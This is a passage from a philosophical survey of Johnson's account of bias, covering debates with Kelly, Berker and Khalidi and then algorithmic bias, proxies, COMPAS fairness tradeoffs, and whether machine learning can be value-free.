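*Philosophical Studies* published a symposium on Kelly's book in 2025. Johnson's contribution, "Bias, Norm, and Function", is a comparison of her account with Kelly's, and she finds something valuable in both. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she argues that hers gives a more comprehensive understanding of bias. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many paradigm cases of bias "are not best understood as involving underdetermination".

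Examples that favour Kelly are easy to find. Suppose a father judges a spelling contest with a dictionary open in front of him, and he keeps accepting his daughter's misspellings. He is clearly biased, even though the dictionary settles how to spell each word and so leaves him no gap in the evidence to fill.

Johnson could reply that the input to the bias must leave the conclusion unsettled, even if the person knows other things that settle it. The fact that the speller is his daughter gives the father no evidence about whether the spelling is right, just as the fact that Mary is a woman does not settle whether she is suited to mathematics. This reply would protect Johnson's definition of social bias but somewhat weaken the idea that social bias belongs with visual bias. The visual system needs its assumption about light because the image does not settle the conclusion. The father disregards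 better evidence that he already has, and no one needs a bias like that in order to learn.

Johnson had already considered a version of this problem in *Varieties of Bias*, where she thanks Kelly for raising it. People with confirmation bias favour evidence for what they already believe, and people with status quo bias prefer to leave things as they are. Neither bias looks like a way of choosing between equally good alternatives, since both can persist when the evidence clearly favours another option. Johnson suggests that a defender of her view could appeal to what these biases are for. Even if the evidence settles a particular case, the bias probably evolved from capacities for handling cases that evidence does not settle.

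It is reasonable to define something by its function even if it sometimes fails to perform it. A heart that has stopped is still a heart. But a thing can lose the function its ancestor had, as penguins' flippers did when they evolved from wings used for flying. Johnson would need to show that confirmation bias still has the function of resolving underdetermination, not just that its ancestor did. She admits that it is hard to say which underdetermination problems such biases evolved to solve. Appealing to evolutionary origins also risks making most of our mental capacities count as biases, because most of them probably evolved in creatures that had to act on incomplete evidence.

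Antony's lecture suggests a different way to handle some of these cases. She separates the biases that make learning possible from biases of interest, which favour conclusions that a person wants to be true. She says biases of interest are "in no way disciplined by the objective state of the ...", which is why tobacco companies should not pay for research on the health effects of smoking. The father's bias fits this description well. Antony's distinction would also mean that some central examples of bias have a different role from the one Johnson thinks all biases share.

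Selim Berker's contribution to the symposium, *Comments on Kelly* (2025), also challenges the neutral concept of bias. Berker argues that we should be suspicious of the claim that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly relies on that sense to deal with counterexamples and to answer sceptics about the external world. He grants the sceptic that we are biased against hypotheses on which the world is an illusion, but maintains that we can still know they are false. Berker argues that distinguishing two senses of "bias" does not help Kelly for either purpose. In his reply, Kelly resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

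If Berker is right, the dictionary definition of bias as a mere tendency or inclination, which Johnson and Antony both appeal to, is a poor guide to what the word means. Johnson could keep her concept as an explication, but it would be less similar to the ordinary concept than she supposes. Antony's example of a stage magician's coin gives some reason to doubt Berker. The magician bent the coin so that it would usually land on one side, and "biased" still seems to be the right word for it even though the audience enjoys the trick.

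### Is bias a natural kind?

In *Cognition and the Structure of Bias*, Johnson claims that social bias is a natural kind, a category that reflects how things really divide up and not just how we find it convenient to sort them. Gold is the usual example, whereas things that weigh less than a kilogram don't form a natural kind. If bias is a natural kind, what we learn about some biases should help us understand others.

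Muhammad Ali Khalidi has a demanding test for kinds of this sort. In *Cognitive Kinds* (2023), he describes them as "nodes in causal networks", so a real kind must have a distinctive place among causes and effects. According to a review of the book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, he thinks episodic memory passes. In *Cognitive Heuristics and Biases* (2023), a chapter written with Joshua Mugg, he argues that cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) are both too varied to pass. They find a better candidate in what they call the myside heuristic, which is closely related to confirmation bias. This is awkward for Johnson because confirmation bias is one of the cases her account handles least well.

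Johnson's disagreement with Khalidi and Mugg is narrower than it looks, because they discuss only human reasoning and decision-making and set aside perception, social bias and machines. According to Johnson, they also agree with her that a neutral concept of bias is more likely to pick out a natural kind than one that makes bias bad by definition. They still disagree about whether a kind needs a common causal origin. Johnson denies this because not all psychological explanation is causal.

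The argument from underdetermination is a good example of what she means. It explains why a child, a deep-sea creature and a computer program would all need biases to learn anything, without mentioning what caused their biases. But we learn little about any particular bias from an explanation this general. Knowing only that Ms. O has a bias, we cannot work out where it came from, how accurate it is or what would change it. Johnson is more cautious in *Varieties of Bias* than she was in her dissertation. She allows that her survey may not conclusively show that bias is a natural kind, but says that looking for one is useful anyway.

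## What the theory implies for machine learning

### Why a learning program needs a bias

The third of Mary's evaluators is a program that learns from examples. In 1980, Tom Mitchell argued that such a program cannot generalize from the examples it has seen to new cases without an inductive bias, meaning an assumption that connects the two. Johnson considers this perhaps the closest historical analogue to her own view.

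A simple count shows why Mitchell was right. Suppose an admissions program's data record whether each applicant has top marks, a strong reference and a research project, so there are eight possible kinds of applicant. Suppose, for simplicity, that applicants of the same kind always have the same outcome. If past records cover five kinds, a rule that fits the records can still predict either success or failure for each of the other three, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules remain. For each unseen kind, four of these rules predict success and four predict failure.

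The program could predict more if it were limited to rules that depend on a single feature. Only one such rule might fit the records, for example that applicants succeed if and only if they have top marks. But a program that predicted success for every kind of applicant with no recorded failures could fit the same records and make different predictions.

The even split does not mean that success and failure are equally likely. Treating all eight rules as equally probable is a further assumption, and a program that made it would learn nothing about the unseen kinds. In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Sterkenburg criticizes some arguments about the limits of learning for relying on a similar assumption.

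### A stereotype that nobody wrote

Johnson illustrates algorithmic bias with a program that gives a new case the most common label among the stored examples most similar to it. It can tell skis from snowboards by their length and width. It can also predict who is good with computers, if an engineer gives it people's ages and a label for each person. The ages and labels below are invented.

| Age | 22 | 25 | 31 | 38 | 44 | 61 | 66 | 69 | 73 | 78 |
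|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good with computers? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

Suppose Jan is 67 and the engineer has set the number of voters, k, to five. The five people closest to Jan in age are 61, 66, 69, 73 and 78. Four of them are bad with computers, so the program classifies Jan as bad with computers too. For someone aged 27, the five voters are 22, 25, 31, 38 and 44, and the program classifies that person as good with computers by four votes to one.

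The code only subtracts ages, finds the smallest differences and counts votes. It contains no rule about older people, and if the engineer swapped every "yes" and "no", the same code would be biased against young people. The bias against older people is truly implicit because the program doesn't represent its content anywhere.

The program's inductive bias is the assumption that people of similar ages are similarly good with computers. The program needs an assumption of this kind to make predictions, but this one does not favour the young or the old. The tendency to rate older people lower comes from the assumption and the examples together, so Mitchell's argument does not show that a program needs that tendency.

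Johnson describes three ways an engineer's training examples might link old age with being bad at computers. The engineer might collect them at a library on a day when teenagers are teaching residents of an assisted-living home to use social media. She might wrongly label older people as bad with computers because of her own prejudice. Or older people might really be worse with computers on average, perhaps because of how society has treated them, and then even careful sampling would produce the same pattern. Johnson thinks many real cases are of the third kind. For example, a program that Caliskan and colleagues trained on 840 billion words from the internet linked women's names more with family than with careers, presumably because the texts did.

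### Do people and programs have the same bias?

Jan's second colleague, who compares Jan with people she remembers, may reason much like this program. But Johnson's definition of social bias covers only mental states. To count the program as socially biased, Johnson must either attribute mental states to it or widen the definition to include other states that carry information. The wider definition seems closer to her view, since *Varieties of Bias* lists a learning algorithm among the things that can realize a social bias.

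This still does not show that the program and the colleague reach the same conclusion. The program would run the same way if "no" meant that a person disliked olives. Johnson allows that theories of meaning might distinguish the contents of human biases from those of algorithmic ones. She also notes, citing work with Dupre, that a program and a judge may both label someone a "recidivism risk" (likely to commit another crime) without reasoning in the same way.

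For a functional account, a difference in content matters more than a difference in reasoning. Johnson identifies a social bias by its inputs and outputs, so a judge and a program can share a bias even if they reason differently. But if the program's output does not mean "bad with computers", it does not have the colleague's bias, however similar their calculations. Johnson could say that the program's output gets its meaning from how people label the examples and use the results. The program would then share the bias only as part of a larger system that includes those people.

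Johnson leaves room for other differences between human and machine bias. We may be able to blame people, but not programs, for their biases. Human biases might also turn out to necessarily involve feelings, which machines might be incapable of having. Her definition does not require a bias to involve feelings, so this discovery would count against the definition as well as the comparison between humans and machines.

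### The Proxy Problem

Deleting people's ages doesn't always stop a program from discriminating by age. If the records also show how much each person trusts Fox News, the program can use that instead, like Jan's third colleague, and still mark down mostly older people. Similarly, a lender's program that has no information about race may use postcodes, because many neighbourhoods are racially homogeneous. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem. It arises without any intention to discriminate, because the program uses whatever helps it predict the labels. If the engineer deletes postcodes too, some other combination of features may predict the labels nearly as well.

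Deleting the proxies can also make the program less accurate. Johnson imagines a philosophy department that judges applicants by their publications without seeing their names. Women write about 14 to 16 per cent of published philosophy papers, although they make up about a quarter of philosophy faculty, so this method will tend to disadvantage them. But a committee that ignored publications would lose some of its best evidence about applicants' research.

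Johnson concludes that there are "no purely algorithmic solutions". An engineer can program any particular compromise between accuracy and avoiding proxies, but she can't determine from the data which compromise is right. How much accuracy she gives up also depends on what she is trying to predict. For example, ignoring publications will seem to reduce accuracy a lot if a good philosopher is defined as one who publishes a lot, but it may reduce accuracy less if the department also cares about teaching.

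Johnson agrees that it may sometimes be better to give the program information about race or sex, so that it can correct for the proxies. This would change the algorithm, but someone would still have to decide what correction is fair. A more lasting remedy is to change society so that the stereotype is no longer predictive.

### What makes something a proxy

In 2020, Johnson used "proxy" for any innocuous-looking feature that correlates with a sensitive one, though she called this a first-pass analysis. This definition covers too much, since almost everything about a person correlates at least slightly with age, race or sex. In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), she asks which of these correlations matter.

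*Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman 2025) reports that, for Johnson, a feature is a proxy for a protected group when past discrimination explains why using it picks out the people it does. More exactly, acts of discrimination against the group must have led, through a chain of causes, to the present use of the feature. Postcodes are a proxy for race if housing discrimination explains why a lender who relies on them turns away the people it does. The paper's subtitle, "proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional", plays on two senses of the word. A proxy need not be chosen on purpose, but it is "intentional" in the philosopher's sense of being about something.

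On this account, a feature can remain a proxy for a group after it stops correlating with membership in that group. Suppose a bank once drew a line around black neighbourhoods and still refuses loans inside it, although the people who live there are now no more likely to be black than those outside. The line would seem to remain a proxy for race, because discrimination explains where the bank drew it. An engineer who searched her data for correlations with race would miss it, so if Johnson is right, finding proxies requires historical as well as statistical evidence.

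Deborah Hellman, a law professor, objects that the account leaves out some clear cases. US law forbids health insurers to use genetic information, and in her example life insurers are forbidden too. Suppose an insurer's program charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a certain genetic disease. Membership looks like a proxy for having the genes, but people would join such groups even if nobody had ever discriminated against them. Johnson's 2020 example seems to have the same problem, since discrimination probably isn't why elderly people trust Fox News.

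Hellman thinks the choice between theories of proxies depends on what we want the concept for. In her view, when we call a feature a proxy, we mean that we should treat using it like using the sensitive trait itself. Someone enforcing a ban on using genetic information should count the Facebook group as a proxy, whatever its history. Johnson's account is more useful for explaining how old discrimination still has effects after people have stopped intending to discriminate.

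It may also help with a difficulty in her definition of social bias. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson adds a fourth evaluator, Dr. R, who rejects Mary because of her standardized test scores and deliberately avoids learning her sex. Johnson suggests that Dr. R may have a gender bias if women score lower because they have less access to test preparation. The definition seems to rule this out, because Dr. R never thinks of Mary as a woman. But if the history behind the scores can make them about women in the relevant sense, Dr. R's input may refer to Mary's sex. Two evaluators with the same thoughts might then differ in whether they are biased, depending on why women scored lower on the test. Johnson seems willing to accept this, since she holds that we cannot fully separate a bias from its environment.

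### Biased data or biased algorithms?

Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, objects that Johnson's 2020 paper addresses only biased data and not bias in algorithms themselves. The text dates from January 2022 but appeared online in May 2025. The objection is largely fair to the 2020 paper, where the nearest-neighbours example is meant to show that harmless code can produce a bias when the data contain one.

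Even in that example, the design affects the result. If the engineer sets k to one instead of five, the program counts only the 66-year-old and classifies Jan as good with computers. Stinson gives a more striking case from Ghadiri and colleagues. A standard method called k-means sorts data into groups by placing a centre for each group so that the total distance from the points to their nearest centres is small. Given a large, spread-out population and a small one some way off, it may put both centres in the large population and treat the small one as outliers. Ghadiri and colleagues changed what the method minimizes, and it then gave each population its own centre without any change to the data.

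Stinson's objection does not apply to Johnson's later work. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023), Johnson sets aside the values that enter through data and examines the design of algorithms itself. She argues that even a superhuman engineer, free from commercial pressure, could not build a value-free algorithm for real use. Her claim does not cover imaginary programs that have no bearing on anyone's life.

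### From canons to values

In this paper, Johnson renames biases "canons of inductive inference" to avoid a dispute about whether "bias" is a negative word. Because data underdetermine conclusions, every learning program needs some canon. A defender of the value-free ideal can accept this, because the ideal only requires engineers to choose their canons for epistemic reasons, such as accuracy and simplicity. It also allows engineers to use social and moral values to choose which problems to work on, as long as they keep those values out of the inference. For example, an engineer could restrict the admissions program to single-feature rules only for their simplicity. Johnson needs further arguments to show that the engineer also relies on social values.

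Two of Johnson's arguments come from the philosopher Helen Longino, who doubts that we can separate epistemic values from social ones. Scientists usually want a new theory to be consistent with accepted ones, but feminists have had reason to prefer novel theories where the accepted ones helped hide women's oppression. According to what Johnson calls the justification argument, one's social and political aims determine which preference to follow. Similarly, an engineer may have to choose between a simple model and a flexible one that allows for more variety. If she defends simplicity as an epistemic value, we can ask why epistemic values should decide, and she cannot answer by appealing to them again.

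This argument may show that epistemic values cannot justify themselves, but it does not show that social values must take their place. Sterkenburg points out that if nothing ultimately justifies going beyond the evidence, social values do not justify it either. The engineer may also have a reason based on accuracy to prefer a simple model, because learning theory offers better guarantees for simple models when there are few examples.

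Johnson prefers the constitutive argument, which holds that an apparently epistemic value takes on the social values of the world where people apply it. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Researchers had simplified their theory by taking male metabolism as the standard. Twenty years later, it emerged that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should have, and that many women were still unfit to drive the next morning.

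A defender of the value-free ideal could reply that the researchers were just inaccurate about women. Johnson would say that researchers must always decide whose bodies to study, and that even an equal sample reflects an egalitarian value. But once regulators ask whether a dose is safe for both sexes, researchers need to test both sexes, whatever they think about equality. Values may then affect only the choice of question and not the inference, which the value-free ideal already allows.

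### The cost of mistakes

The argument from inductive risk relies less on the nature of epistemic values. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that nobody can accept a hypothesis without deciding how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Johnson applies this to a program that recognizes human shapes. Accuracy of 70 per cent may be acceptable if the program turns on the lights in an office, but it should be nearly perfect if the program stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. The engineer cannot work out from the images alone how many mistakes to allow. Heather Douglas adds that scientists should take extra care because people trust them as experts. Johnson thinks this applies at least as much to programs, whose judgments can affect far more people.

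Johnson's main example is COMPAS, a program that gave American judges scores for how likely defendants were to reoffend. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica examined more than seven thousand cases and found that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then showed that a program cannot make its scores mean the same thing for two groups and also give both groups the same rates of each kind of error, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly.

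An invented example shows how the conflict arises. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 per cent of the people a program flags reoffend, and so do 20 per cent of those it does not flag. If 50 out of 100 people in the first group reoffend, the program must have flagged 75 people, 30 of them wrongly. If 30 out of 100 in the second group reoffend, it must have flagged 25, 10 of them wrongly. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but the program has flagged 30 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, and only 10 of the 70 in the second.

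Johnson treats the debate over which measure of fairness to use as one about inductive risk, since people are weighing the harms of different mistakes. Sterkenburg suggests that a measure of fairness may instead specify what we want a program to achieve, and that the problem of going beyond the evidence arises only when we ask how to achieve it. On this view, choosing the measure is a moral decision, but it comes before the inference.

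### Can a program just report probabilities?

Defenders of the value-free ideal reply to the argument from inductive risk that a scientist need not accept or reject a hypothesis, because she can report how probable it is and let others decide what to do. COMPAS seems to fit this description. Its makers presented the score as one step in an assessment, and a judge could use it to set bail or to decide who should get help to avoid reoffending.

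Rudner had already answered that to report a probability is to accept a hypothesis about what the probability is, which could also be mistaken. His opponents respond that having a degree of confidence does not involve accepting anything. Johnson notes that this response may be more plausible for programs than for scientists, because a program may come closer to ideal probabilistic reasoning. She grants the point for the sake of argument, but answers that most learning programs also sort, label and decide, and would be much less useful if they only assigned probabilities.

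This is a good answer to someone who thinks that the programs we actually use are value-free. It is a weaker defence of her claim that no useful algorithm could be value-free, because a program that only reports probabilities can still be useful to a doctor or a judge. Johnson adds that the reply does not affect the two arguments she takes from Longino. But once she has granted the point about probabilities, her claim about such programs depends on those arguments, which are the less secure part of her case.

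Sterkenburg similarly finds the arguments from underdetermination and from Longino "too quick" and not fully successful. He sets aside the argument from inductive risk, though he notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument against the ideal. His main example is a program that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They designed it on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere. This assumption is an inductive bias, but they had an epistemic reason for it, since they believed it was true of images.

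Sterkenburg still agrees with Johnson that engineers cannot avoid non-epistemic judgments in practice. LeCun and colleagues, for example, needed a measure of error that their training method could work with, and accuracy alone did not determine which one to use. Sterkenburg leaves open whether this kind of convenience belongs with the social and moral values that Johnson has in mind. If it does not, the example of the digit reader only partly supports her view. But he thinks social considerations plausibly affect the design of learning algorithms, because engineers cannot neatly separate choosing an error measure from deciding what a program is for.
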